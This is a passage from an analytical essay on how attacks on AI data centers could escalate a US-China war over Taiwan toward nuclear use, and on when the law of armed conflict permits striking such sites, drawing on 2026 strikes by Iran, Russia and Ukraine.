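A cyberattack costs less than a physical strike, and a government can deny responsibility for it. It could still lead to nuclear escalation, because American policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. The attacker might also lose a source of intelligence, because the access it used to stop Maven might have let it read American plans. The coalition had the same reason to leave some Iraqi communications working in 1991.

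A brief cyberattack at the start of a war is therefore the most plausible way to disrupt American AI planning, but it makes a poor threat. Missiles can be displayed and tested in public, but a government that proved it could shut down Maven would show the Pentagon what to repair. It would have to keep the details secret, and American leaders might not believe a threat they could not check.

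## A crisis between the United States and China

A war between the United States and China would most likely begin over Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims. China might blockade the island's ports or bombard it, and the United States might send forces to help. Both countries' militaries are adopting AI to watch for attacks, find targets and compare plans, so each would have a reason to disrupt the other's data centers in the first hours of a war. Some of the same computers, sensors and networks may also help detect a nuclear attack or control nuclear weapons, so attacking them could frighten the other government more than the attacker intended.

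### How a conventional war could threaten China's nuclear forces

In *Would China Go Nuclear?*, the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge (2017) thinks a conventional war with the United States could lead China to break its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, if American attacks destroyed or endangered parts of its nuclear arsenal. She calls such attacks conventional counterforce. American commanders could cause this result without intending it, because China's nuclear and conventional forces share so much.

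*The U.S.-China Nuclear Relationship* (Talmadge 2021), testimony to a congressional commission, explains that China uses the same shore-based radio transmitters to reach its attack submarines and the submarines that carry its nuclear missiles. The US Navy would want to silence those transmitters to protect its ships, but that would also cut Chinese leaders off from their nuclear-armed submarines. Sinking the attack submarines would make matters worse, because they escort the nuclear-armed ones.

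American attacks on land targets could also weaken China's nuclear forces. China's DF-21 missile comes in nuclear and conventional versions, and the brigades that operate them belong to the same bases and may share roads, depots and communications. Crews can reportedly switch the newer DF-26 quickly between the two kinds of warhead, so each DF-26 launcher that American aircraft destroyed would reduce China's ability to launch a nuclear strike. American forces would also attack coastal radars and air defenses, which would open a path for aircraft towards nuclear forces further inland.

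Chinese leaders might accept any one of these losses. But Talmadge worries that if they suffered all of them during a war, with poor information, they might conclude that the United States was trying to disarm them. They could then use a few nuclear weapons to force an end to the fighting, for example by destroying an American air base or exploding a weapon over the sea as a warning.

Her historical case is the 1969 border conflict between China and the Soviet Union. Chinese troops ambushed Soviet guards in March, and China's leaders at first dismissed Moscow's veiled nuclear threats. They took the threats seriously after learning that Soviet officials had discussed a nuclear attack with other governments. They believed three times that an attack was imminent, and once suspected that a plane bringing Soviet negotiators was carrying nuclear weapons. They put China's nuclear forces on alert.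 Soviet archives later showed that Moscow had never intended to attack.

Dennis Blair, a former commander of American forces in the Pacific, rejects Talmadge's conclusion. In 2015 he put the likelihood of a nuclear crisis between the two countries "somewhere between nil and zero". In his reply to her, published as Arcanum's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2018), he says she ignores how high the threshold for nuclear use would be and assumes an immediate, full-scale American assault. A president could order a smaller campaign, but Talmadge points out in her Foreign Affairs essay, also available as Majalla's *Beijing's Nuclear Option*, that a president would find it hard to spare bases on the mainland while missiles from them were killing American troops.

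There is also evidence that Chinese leaders would hold back. For *Dangerous Confidence?*, Cunningham and Fravel (2019) studied Chinese-language sources and interviewed Chinese strategists, who doubted that anyone could control a nuclear war once it had begun. Leaders who believe this would probably avoid even limited nuclear use. Talmadge acknowledges that the limited strikes she describes are her own deduction and that Chinese experts usually deny that China plans them. But she argues that peacetime beliefs may change during a war, as they did in 1969.

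Cunningham and Fravel are still concerned, because American decision-makers are more confident than Chinese ones that they could control a nuclear war. Chinese leaders who expect a conventional war to stay conventional may take more risks in one, including attacking American computing facilities. American leaders may respond with nuclear threats that they consider limited but China sees as the start of a catastrophe.

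China has greatly enlarged its arsenal and built hundreds of missile silos since Talmadge first made her argument. A larger force is harder to disarm, so Chinese leaders should have less reason to panic over the loss of a few launchers or submarines. But extra missiles do not protect the warning and communications systems that direct the force, so those systems are still a weakness.

### Acton's three routes to nuclear escalation

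James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, focuses on this weakness. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton 2018) examines conventional attacks on systems that serve both nuclear and conventional operations. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton 2019) calls such an attack incidental if the attacker wants only to hamper the enemy's conventional forces but also weakens its nuclear command and control.

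He gives four reasons why the danger is growing. Conventional weapons can now reach more command systems, including satellites. The nuclear powers rely more on shared equipment. To save money, the United States has kept fewer backups since the Cold War, and nobody outside China and Russia knows whether those countries have done the same. Finally, all three countries are developing plans for conventional war that include attacks on command systems.

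Acton describes three ways an incidental attack could lead to nuclear war. One is crisis instability, in which a government fears it will lose its nuclear forces unless it uses them. The risk rises if a government plans to launch under attack, and in 2019 Acton thought China might adopt such a policy, at least during crises. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* describes Chinese efforts to react faster to an incoming strike.

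Acton calls the second route misinterpreted warning. American early-warning satellites would detect a nuclear attack, but they also help regional missile defenses prepare for conventional missiles. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, he gives the example of Russia attacking these satellites so that its conventional missiles can reach targets in Europe. From the American side, he says, "it looks like Russia is preparing for nuclear war." China's radars have a similar double role, because the country's air defenses protect both nuclear and conventional forces, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2018).

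The third is the damage-limitation window. The United States plans to limit the damage it would suffer in a nuclear war by destroying enemy nuclear weapons before launch. This requires working sensors and communications. If American leaders thought they were about to lose these, they might feel they had to act at once or abandon the plan. Acton stresses that the plan would almost certainly fail against China or Russia. It could still cause escalation, because political leaders might not know this.

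### When the shared system is a data center

Acton and Talmadge wrote about radars, satellites, transmitters and missiles. Neither China nor the United States is known to send nuclear launch orders through a commercial cloud, but either could use a data center to process warning data that also serves its conventional forces.

| Route to escalation | What could happen with a shared data center |
|---|---|
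| Crisis instability | The United States destroys a site that guides Chinese anti-ship missiles, and China loses part of its warning of nuclear attack |
| Misinterpreted warning | China disables a cloud region to slow American planning, and American officers think it is hiding preparations for a nuclear launch |
| Damage-limitation window | American leaders expect to lose the computers that track Chinese missile launchers and feel pressure to attack the launchers first |

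A data center's function is harder to identify from outside than that of the older systems. Analysts can work out roughly what a radar or transmitter is for from photographs or its signals, but they cannot tell which programs a data center is running, and its operator can change them in minutes. A commander trying to avoid nuclear systems might therefore not know which data centers to spare.

Failover between data centers could make a careful attack plan outdated overnight. For example, American planners might avoid a Chinese site that they know processes nuclear warning data and destroy another that handles only conventional targeting. If Chinese engineers had moved the warning work to the second site after a power failure the day before, the attack would interrupt the service that the planners meant to protect.

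On the other hand, a warning program can fail over to another data center if the radar data can still reach it, whereas a destroyed radar leaves a gap until someone repairs or replaces it. A government that has tested its backups therefore has less reason to treat the loss of one data center as the first step in an attempt to disarm it.

Combining data from different sensors can also make false alarms harder to catch. Nuclear powers have traditionally wanted two independent kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, such as a satellite that detects the rocket flame and a radar that tracks the missile. This is called dual phenomenology. The Jamestown Foundation argues that the PLA's attempts to merge data from many sensors, and its emphasis on speed, weaken this safeguard and make false alarms more likely. Even if the satellite and radar are independent, a fault or an intruder in the AI system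 that merges their data could corrupt both reports at once.

Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But a president who makes that decision personally may still rely on software to learn whether an attack has begun.

Cyber operations add a risk that missiles do not. Acton warns that a government could mistake espionage in its early-warning system for a destructive attack. The two are easy to confuse because they may begin in much the same way. In a shared cloud, a spy looking for conventional war plans might also enter a network that carries nuclear warning data, perhaps without realizing it.

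### An invented crisis over Taiwan

Each step in this hypothetical crisis uses a mechanism already described. On the first day, China begins to blockade Taiwan. American software compares satellite images and detects that Chinese missile launchers have left their bases. Chinese software detects that American bombers have moved to other airfields. Both findings are correct, but launchers and bombers move to avoid attack as well as to prepare for one. AI helps each side's staff notice more of these movements sooner, but it doesn't reveal the reason for them.

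On the third day, a cloud region that American planners use stops working for six hours. Engineers suspect a faulty update, like the accident that disrupted Amazon's data centers in northern Virginia in October 2025, but intelligence officers suspect China. American leaders may retaliate against China for an accident, or dismiss a real attack and lose more sites the next day.

On the fifth day, a Chinese missile badly damages an American destroyer. American planners identify a data center in eastern China that they believe uses satellite images to find targets for such missiles. Destroying it might save a carrier with 5,000 people on board. One analyst thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the site also processes data from China's warning radars, but the president approves the strike.

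On the sixth day, Chinese leaders receive late and incomplete radar reports. American aircraft are attacking air defenses along the coast. Before the strike, Chinese software could have shown that none of the aircraft was heading for the missile silos in the interior. Now the leaders have to guess, and they put some of their nuclear forces on higher alert. American satellites detect the change, and American software classifies it as a possible preparation for launch.

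Neither government has decided to fight a nuclear war. The strike on the data center deprived China of information it needed to target ships, but the same information could also have reassured its leaders. Talmadge makes a similar point about American military practice, which routinely includes blinding the enemy and so makes it harder for the enemy to see how much of its nuclear force has survived.

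### When striking first seems to pay

A simple calculation shows how vulnerable computing could affect the decision to start such a war. It adapts Schelling's model of surprise attack and uses invented numbers.

Each government can strike or wait. If both wait, neither loses anything. A government that waits while the other strikes loses *s*. If both strike, each loses *b*. A government that starts the war alone loses *k*. Let *p* be the chance, in a leader's mind, that the other side will strike. The expected loss is *ps* from waiting and *pb* + (1 − *p*)*k* from striking, so striking seems better when

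*p* > *k* / (*k* + *s* − *b*)

Suppose *k* is 50, *b* is 70 and *s* is 100. The threshold is then 50 / 80, or about 63 percent. A leader who sees a 70 percent chance of attack expects to lose 70 by waiting and 64 by striking, so the leader strikes. If the country has computing that would survive a first strike, and this lowers *s* to 75, the threshold rises to about 91 percent. The same leader now expects to lose 52.5 by waiting and 64 by striking, so the leader waits.

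| Invented case | *k* | *b* | *s* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable computing | 50 | 70 | 100 | 0.63 |
| Survivable computing | 50 | 70 | 75 | 0.91 |
| Survivable computing that also helps when both strike | 50 | 60 | 75 | 0.77 |
| Vulnerable computing and a cheap way to start | 20 | 70 | 100 | 0.40 |
| Survivable computing and a cheap way to start | 20 | 70 | 75 | 0.80 |

The threshold depends on the difference between *s* and *b*, which is the extra harm a country suffers because it waited and was hit first. Backup data centers that reduced both losses by 25 would make war less damaging but leave the threshold at 0.63. Backups improve stability most when they remove this extra harm.

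The last two rows show why an attack can be dangerous even when the leader who orders it thinks it is harmless. A leader who regards a cyberattack on data centers as a fairly harmless first move may set *k* at 20. If computing is vulnerable, believing there is a 40 percent chance of being attacked is then enough to justify attacking first. The leader may also be wrong about *k*, because it depends on how the other side responds.

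These examples probably exaggerate the importance of computing. The loss of planning software would be small compared with the lives, ships and trade lost in a war between the United States and China, and commanders might adapt to working without it within days. If losing its AI made up only 5 of the 100 that a waiting country would lose, protecting it would raise the threshold only from 0.63 to 0.67. The effect would be larger if one side depended on AI to find moving targets in the opening hours, or if the same attack damaged its nuclear warning system.

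### A limited attack or a wider war

Once a war over Taiwan had begun, leaders might see attacks on data centers as a way to apply pressure without killing many people or touching nuclear forces. A data center has fewer staff than a warship, and a cyberattack may kill nobody and may be reversible. Slowing the enemy's planning could also give both governments time to negotiate. Attacking a data center might well be less dangerous than sinking a carrier. Russia and Ukraine destroyed each other's data centers without obviously changing the kind of war they were fighting.

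That precedent applies poorly to the United States and China. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia did not have to fear that a strike in Kyiv would blind a nuclear power. Russia and Ukraine could also hit each other with similar weapons. American cruise missiles could reach data centers in eastern China, while China would find it hard to hit the American mainland without nuclear weapons. China could respond by launching a cyberattack or hitting American data centers in other countries.

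China could also build conventional missiles with enough range to reach the United States. Acton observes that China, Russia and the United States all seem interested in longer-range conventional ballistic missiles. Such a missile would look much like a nuclear one to American radars. Answering an American missile strike with one could therefore be the form of retaliation that is easiest to mistake for the start of a nuclear war.

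A limited attack also stays limited only if the victim sees it as limited. An attacker may consider a strike on a data center less serious than one on an air base because fewer people work there. The victim may consider it more serious because hospitals and banks also depend on the data center, or because the victim's military uses it to watch for nuclear missiles. American and Chinese leaders have not agreed on how serious each kind of attack is, so they would probably have to infer each other's views from the attacks themselves, when both had less information than usual.

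Errors would also become more likely because staff who lost their software would work with older data and under more pressure. A missing report about a nuclear launcher could lead a cautious officer to assume the worst.

Cyberattacks on systems that clearly serve only conventional forces are therefore the best option for a limited step, although the victim may still misread them, as Acton warns. Missile strikes on large mainland data centers are much more dangerous, because the attacker is unlikely to know everything that runs there. An attack on a ship or a missile battery may kill more people than such a strike but carry less risk of nuclear war.

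States may prepare attacks on data centers long before a crisis. Clancy and Naugle think it plausible that rivals will target the data centers that train and run military AI, and compare this to Cold War target lists of aircraft, airfields and nuclear silos. They also expect information campaigns that stir up existing local opposition to data centers and the power and water projects they need. A target list drawn up in peacetime could help planners avoid nuclear-related sites, but only if someone records which sites those are and keeps the record up to date.

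### Data centers in other countries

An attacker that wanted to avoid striking the other's homeland might instead strike data centers in neutral states, which UNIDIR is concerned about. In a Taiwan crisis, Chinese leaders might think that hitting an American-owned data center in a third country was less likely to bring nuclear retaliation than hitting one in Virginia. But the host country would still have been attacked, and it might join the war or ask the United States to defend it.

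Taiwan is building data centers and cable connections in the south of the island, away from Taipei. Vogt and Kollars, in the Modern War Institute article, note that most invasion scenarios focus on major ports and the area around the capital. They suggest that China might instead want to seize the southern sites intact. Taiwan or the United States would then have a reason to disable the chips before Chinese troops arrived, and might destroy the data centers to do so.

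China is more likely to put pressure on Malaysia than to attack it. American, Chinese and other companies have built many data centers in Johor, next to Singapore, which has little room for more. Vogt and Kollars find it hard to imagine China attacking Malaysia directly, but they think it might use diplomatic pressure to deny American companies access to their facilities, or try to restrict data passing from Johor to Singapore, which provides logistical support to American forces. A missile strike on Johor would also endanger Chinese investments there.

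Brookings describes why such a call might work. A company's foreign data centers are subject to local law, so the host government may be able to make the company disclose data or change its operations. If the American AI industry came to depend on sites abroad, host governments could use that dependence as leverage in a diplomatic dispute or crisis. Moving large training clusters home would be slow and expensive.

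Dependence could also draw the United States into new promises to defend the host countries. Brookings compares this dependence to the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, though it does not expect AI infrastructure to become as concentrated. The agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia that President Trump announced in May 2025 would put advanced computing clusters in a region that Iran has already attacked. Brookings notes that a host government cannot guarantee a data center's physical safety in a negotiated agreement.

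How much the United States would lose in a war depends on what its companies run in data centers abroad. Companies have a commercial reason to run inference near customers, because it shortens the delay before each answer, but training does not need to be near users. If foreign sites mainly answer questions from civilians, China would gain little military advantage by attacking them, and the United States could keep its planning software at home. Training clusters abroad are more worrying because, although losing them would not affect the battle, their value might tempt an enemy to attack and oblige Washington to protect them.

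### Deterrence policy and the new incident channel

It is unclear whether the United States would retaliate for an attack on a private company's data center, and some researchers want the government to say more. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging American AI. The proposal ranked first for importance in an exercise based on a workshop with 14 participants from industry, government and civil society. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for AI security companies that could benefit from its other recommendations.

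The strategy would consist of a detailed, mostly classified document to guide American agencies and a short public statement warning rivals that attacks have consequences, without committing to a specific response. Researchers would first work out how the response should differ for model theft, sabotage of infrastructure, attacks on suppliers and coercion of staff. They would also study which legal powers the government already has and how rivals would perceive different American positions. The responses named in the proposal are sanctions and diplomatic penalties.

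According to Gekker and colleagues, American officials can usually identify who carried out a major cyberattack, but proving it in public is harder, so a rival can deny responsibility. They add that a very specific threat of retaliation may force the government to escalate when it would rather not, while a vague one may not be believed. Publicly calling data centers strategic assets could also alert rivals to the centers' value and vulnerability, and so encourage attacks.

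The proposal is better suited to peacetime theft and sabotage than to a war over Taiwan. Sanctions would add little if the two countries were already sinking each other's ships. A general promise to defend AI assets would not help Chinese commanders distinguish an ordinary data center from one that supports the American nuclear early-warning system. The United States might need to warn China privately about such sites, which would reveal something about where they are.

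Acton thinks a public warning could help if its language were milder than that of the 2018 nuclear posture review, which threatened nuclear retaliation for nonnuclear attacks on nuclear command systems. He calls that threat disproportionate and likely to seem like bluster. He puts more hope in measures that a government can take alone, such as making one senior official responsible for considering these risks in war plans and in the purchase of new systems. That official could keep nuclear warning work out of shared data centers and make planners check whether Chinese sites are used for such work before proposing to attack them.

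Such measures matter partly because each side may not want to reassure the other completely. Talmadge suggests that China may see an advantage in mixing its nuclear and conventional forces, because the mixture makes the United States more cautious. A government could likewise try to protect an important data center by deliberately placing nuclear-related work there. This might make an attack less likely, but it would make any attack that did happen far more dangerous. Nuclear-related work could also end up in such a data center simply because it was cheaper or more convenient to run there.

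Direct communication could help with some of these misunderstandings. When Talmadge wrote in 2018, the two countries had a military hotline that did not connect their political leaders. She recommended tested links that leaders and senior officers could use during a war. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents.

In the invented crisis, a channel like this would be most useful on the third day, when American officials did not know why their cloud region had failed. They could ask China about the failure while their engineers investigated. A denial would prove little by itself, but it would give both governments a reason to wait for the engineers' findings. The channel would be less useful on the fifth day, because the United States would be very unlikely to warn China before destroying a data center. Afterwards, American officials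 could say that they had attacked the site because of the anti-ship missiles and did not intend to attack China's nuclear forces. Chinese leaders might believe this more readily if the two governments had already used the channel for smaller incidents, and if the people answering it could reach military commanders quickly.

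## When a data center is a lawful target

Commanders choosing targets in a war over Taiwan would have to follow the law of armed conflict, as Iran, Russia and Ukraine had to in 2026. This law governs how states fight and binds the aggressor and the victim equally. The United Nations Charter separately governs whether a state may use force at all. The law of armed conflict allows attacks only on military objectives and treats every other object as civilian, with no category in between for buildings that serve both soldiers and civilians.

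Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, defines a military objective. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol, according to Just Security, but Iran, Israel and the United States are not. The definition still binds those three as customary law, the rules that states follow because they consider them obligatory. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Military objectives* notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also regards the definition as customary.

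### The two conditions

An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage at the time. "Use" refers to what armed forces do with the object now, and "purpose" to what they intend to do with it later.

In *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* (Just Security), the lawyers Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt consider the contribution condition fairly easy to meet. A data center that stores intelligence, supports planning or runs military AI would qualify. The advantage condition is stricter because the attacker needs enough information to expect a real gain, not a speculative one. On the prevailing view, an attacker in doubt must treat the object as civilian.

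Lawyers disagree about how backups affect the military advantage of destroying a data center. Suppose an army keeps the same satellite images in five data centers. Klonowska and Schmitt think that destroying one would still bring a small but definite advantage, and UNIDIR also says that the assessment should ignore backups. Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu of West Point, in Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), argue that the advantage might be too small to make the data center a military objective. If Alcala and Nasu are right, good backups could make an attack unlawful as well as less useful. Otherwise, backups matter legally only when the attacker weighs the military gain against the harm to civilians.

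### Three kinds of data center

A data center that only armed forces use is the simplest case. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept that a center supporting the Pentagon's main cloud contract is a lawful target. Microsoft runs its Pentagon-only cloud regions from Des Moines, Iowa, and Northern Virginia, so an enemy at war with the United States would have a strong legal case for attacking those sites. But a center that holds government data is not always a target. Klonowska and Schmitt give the example of one that holds only park rangers' personnel files.

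A mixed cloud region is harder to judge, partly because it contains many buildings. The test applies to each building, and a company's contract with an army is not enough to make all its sites targets. Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* makes a similar point about a Russian online retailer's warehouses that Ukraine attacked in July. An attacker may sometimes assess the parts of an air defense network together because they perform one military function, but the warehouses had only an owner in common. By the same reasoning, military work in one Amazon building does not make another building a target if it serves only shops and banks.

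Under the dominant view, an entire building can become a military objective if it serves military operations, even if most of its customers are civilians. Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, doubt that an attacker could lawfully bomb it. They think that because a missile cannot hit only the military servers, the attack may be indiscriminate, meaning that the attacker cannot direct it at a specific military target or limit its effects. They conclude that the law generally prohibits attacks on data centers. That conclusion goes too far for a building that an army uses heavily, but it is a reasonable presumption for an ordinary commercial site.

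The attacker also has to know what the data center is used for, but León Castellanos-Jankiewicz of the Asser Institute in The Hague told The Intercept that even cloud companies may not know which services a particular data center supports. The attacker's information has to be recent, because operators can move work between sites.

The third case is a site that trains commercial models and has no current military use. Anthropic trained Claude partly in an Amazon data center in Indiana, and American forces reportedly used Claude in the war with Iran. Klonowska and Schmitt say that a site does not become a lawful target just because it trained a model before the fighting. Kalpouzos thinks it could become one if it were still training the model for military operations, for example by improving the model's ability to classify objects.

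Alcala and Nasu interpret "purpose" more broadly. They argue that a contract for military use can be enough evidence of what an enemy intends, and that servers with the specific capabilities an army needs could also qualify before the army uses them. They give the example of simulating nuclear weapons on El Capitan, an American government supercomputer. Almost any large AI cluster could run battlefield simulations, so this reading might expose much of the AI industry to attack in wartime. Alcala and Nasu limit it by requiring a definite military advantage and warning against any presumption that a data center is a target. Klonowska and Schmitt are stricter and require future military use to be almost certain.

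This disagreement bears on threats to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence. During a war, Alcala and Nasu's reading would help an attacker argue that a training cluster was a military objective. In peacetime, the attacker would first need a right to use force. The UN Charter recognizes self-defense against an armed attack, which does not include a model that might become dangerous in two years. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a violation of the Charter.

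### Proportionality and indirect harm

Commanders also may not attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". They must take feasible precautions to reduce this harm. If the attacker could realistically use a cyber operation to cut off the army's data without destroying the building, it should do so.

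This rule is hard to apply to data centers because most of the harm from attacking one happens outside the building. The table gives the position on each kind of harm, mostly following Klonowska and Schmitt.

| Expected harm | Does the attacker have to count it? |
|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries among staff and neighbors | Yes |
| Damage to civilian servers in a building that also serves an army | Yes according to the ICRC, no according to the United States and Israel |
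| Deaths because a hospital loses an essential service | Yes, if the attacker could foresee them |
| Blocked payments or failed apps | No, unless they lead to physical harm such as severe hunger |
| Systems that stop working without physical damage | Unsettled |
| Loss of civilian data | Disputed |

Moffet and Travers stress that an outage could easily have physical effects, since transport, water supplies and hospitals may all depend on the same data center. They suggest that attacking such a site might also break the rule that protects objects civilians need to survive. The narrower approach gives commanders something they can assess, but it leaves out most of what people in the Gulf and Russia experienced in 2026, when millions lost services and few suffered an injury that anyone could trace to an outage.

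Backups can affect whether an attack is lawful. Suppose a data center runs an army's targeting software and the controls of a city's desalination plant. If the army has a spare site and the city does not, an attack might delay the army by an hour and leave the city without water for a week. A government that backs up its military computing but not its civilian services makes an attack on the shared site harder to justify, but leaves its own people exposed if the enemy attacks anyway.

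The International Criminal Court has already considered attacks on infrastructure that serves both armies and civilians. In 2024 its judges issued arrest warrants for Sergei Shoigu, Russia's former defense minister, and Valery Gerasimov, its top general, over missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity grid. The Star Tribune reports that the judges found reasonable grounds to believe that Russia had directed the strikes at civilian objects, and that the expected civilian harm would have been clearly excessive even where an installation might have been a military objective. The warrants are not convictions, but the same reasoning would apply to a data center whose loss cut off water or medical care.

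### NATO's 1999 attack on Serbian television

The closest precedent for bombing a communications center that served both civilian and military purposes is NATO's attack on the Belgrade headquarters of Radio Television of Serbia. NATO bombed the building during the night on 23 April 1999, as part of its campaign to force Yugoslavia to withdraw its forces from Kosovo. The attack killed 16 people, and the station was broadcasting again within hours.

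NATO justified bombing the station by saying that the broadcasting network carried military communications, and its officials also called the station an instrument of President Slobodan Milošević's propaganda. The prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked a committee to review the bombing campaign. In 2000 the committee concluded that propaganda alone would not have made the station a lawful target, but it accepted that NATO had aimed mainly at the Yugoslav command and control network. It judged the number of deaths high but not clearly disproportionate and recommended no investigation.

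Amnesty International disagreed and called the attack a war crime. It reported that NATO officials had said they attacked the headquarters because of its propaganda role. The committee had relied heavily on NATO's public statements, which makes its conclusion less secure. The committee also assessed the attack as part of a campaign against many transmitters and relay stations, so it gave less weight to how briefly broadcasting was interrupted.

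A state that bombs data centers could make a similar argument about a whole network, but to do so honestly it would need evidence that the buildings worked together for the armed forces. The Belgrade attack killed 16 people and interrupted broadcasts for only a few hours, which shows how little an attack on a dual-use target may achieve.

### The reasons given by Iran, Russia and Ukraine

Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards had struck Amazon "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy. Klonowska and Schmitt point out that an attacker has to establish that role before attacking. Iran's later claim that Amazon hosted American military work in Bahrain would be a better justification if Iran had evidence for it. American rules generally require cloud contractors to keep Pentagon data in the United States or on its bases, unless an official authorizes an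 exception. But Klonowska and Schmitt add that forces in the region might still have used nearby computers to run AI with less delay.

Moffet and Travers call the Iranian strikes likely war crimes. Klonowska and Schmitt say there is too little public information for a definitive judgment, which is the safer conclusion because the legality depends partly on what Iranian commanders knew. Iran still had to resolve its doubts before striking, and it has published nothing to show that it did. Its threats against unfinished data centers are harder to defend, because economic loss alone is not a military advantage. However, the United States takes the unusually broad view that objects sustaining an enemy's war effort can be lawful targets, and Iran could try to use that argument against American companies.

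Russia's official claim that the Ukrainian military used the sites that were struck fits the legal test better. But a retired colonel interviewed in Sputnik's *Russia Strikes Data Centers to Cripple Digital Backbone of Ukraine’s Military Command* (2026) said the aim was to disrupt infrastructure that supports the state, the military and the economy, and he listed lost radio and television links among the results. Another commentator, Andrei Marochko, told the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty that most data center capacity in Ukraine supports military action, but he gave no figures.

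Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation* reports that Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said attacks on data centers endangered rapid alerts about missiles and drones. If Russia could foresee that people would die because a warning came late, it had to count those deaths even on the narrow view of indirect harm. It also had to count people near the buildings, several of whom died in the September attack on the Datagroup site. Some of Russia's targets may have been military objectives, but the military gain would still have had to justify these risks.

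Ukraine's stated reasons were also mixed. Its strikes on Yandex aimed to disrupt military planning and communications, according to Fakti.bg's *Data Center Strikes*, an English version of a Politico report. A senior official familiar with the operation also said Ukraine wanted to show Russia that "both sides can play in this game". Retaliation is not a legal justification, because Additional Protocol I bans reprisals against civilian objects. President Zelensky also credited the strikes with the disputed fall in Russian disinformation, according to CNA's *Ukraine’s drone strikes on Russian data centres*. Even if he was right, the 1999 committee's reasoning suggests that silencing propaganda would not be enough to make a data center a lawful target.

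Zelensky gave a more specific reason for the July attacks on the Russian retailer's warehouses, saying they supplied parts for drones and navigation equipment. If true, that would have made them lawful targets, as Just Security explains. Ukraine has not published comparable detail about what the army ran at Yandex. Joseph Jarnacki of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, told Politico that attacks on data centers probably violate the law. Putin's November decree on requisitioning private data center capacity could strengthen Ukraine's case for future strikes on the centers concerned, but it cannot justify the October strikes.

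That month, Milanovic and Schmitt wrote about both countries' justifications in *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (2026), which examines four major questions of international law that the attacks raise. Courts may eventually have to answer some of them, and would need to know which military services, if any, were running in each building when the missile or drone hit.

### Whether data is an object

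Lawyers disagree about whether a hacker who deletes a city's land records without damaging any equipment has attacked a civilian object. The treaty that governs the International Criminal Court forbids attacks on civilian objects but doesn't define "object", according to the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2024). Additional Protocol I defines civilian objects only as objects that are not military objectives. The question matters in Ukraine, where Russian hackers have used more than 15 types of malware designed to destroy data and systems.

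The dispute over whether data is an object matters less for a missile strike, because servers and buildings are certainly objects, but it affects how much harm the attacker must count. The customer files that Amazon could not restore in the Gulf, and the data that Yandex lost, would count for more if the law protected data itself. Treating data as an object would also have a disadvantage for defenders. Military files could then themselves be military objectives, which UNIDIR warns could lead an attacker to destroy the infrastructure that holds them. *Scenario 12* of the Cyber Law Toolkit applies the rules to military data, essential civilian records and propaganda, and shows that lawyers may need to treat files on the same server differently.

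### Whether engineers can lose protection

Data center engineers are civilians, so an enemy may not target them unless they take a direct part in hostilities, and then only while they do so. The ICRC's guidance requires a close causal link between a person's act and the harm to the enemy. An engineer who replaces failed drives for thousands of customers does not meet this requirement, but one who operates targeting software for a unit during an attack may. Many jobs fall between these two, such as repairing a military AI service while commanders are using it.

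UNIDIR expects armies to send more technicians from private companies to the front or near it, which would make such cases more common. A technician who keeps civilian status is still in danger inside a lawful target. The attacker has to count the expected harm to that person when assessing proportionality, but the presence of a few technicians would seldom make an attack on an important military site unlawful.

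### What a neutral country owes

A neutral country must not let a belligerent use its territory for military operations. The 1907 Hague Convention on neutrality in land war forbids belligerents to set up military communications stations on neutral territory, but it does not require the neutral to stop them using ordinary telegraph and telephone networks. Nobody has settled whether a commercial data center is more like a military station or an ordinary network. Renting general cloud services to a foreign army looks like leaving a telephone network open to everyone, while running a cluster that finds targets for that army every hour looks more like hosting a military station.

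Israel reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls in Microsoft data centers in the Netherlands. Microsoft cut off an Israeli intelligence unit's access in 2025, ending an arrangement that might have raised difficult questions for the Dutch government. If a neutral state fails to prevent unlawful military use of a data center on its territory, some lawyers think the other belligerent may attack the site as a last resort, while others think it may do so only with the neutral state's consent. The issue did not arise in the same way for Amazon's data centers in the UAE and Bahrain. Klonowska and Schmitt argue that Iran had started an armed conflict with both countries by bombarding targets beyond the American bases there.

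The analyst Alexei Leonkov said in Sputnik's *Russia’s Methodical Data Center Strikes Wiping Out Ukraine’s Dual-Use Digital Infrastructure* (2026) that Ukraine could turn to data centers in Estonia and the South Caucasus, which were outside Russia's operation. Estonia belongs to NATO, so a missile strike there could bring the alliance into the war even if the data center were a lawful target. Russia may prefer sabotage that it can deny. CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) reports an attempted arson at a data center in Vilnius, Lithuania, on 18 October and claims that Russia commissioned it, though the target was more likely satellite equipment stored there.

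### The defender's duty to separate and protect

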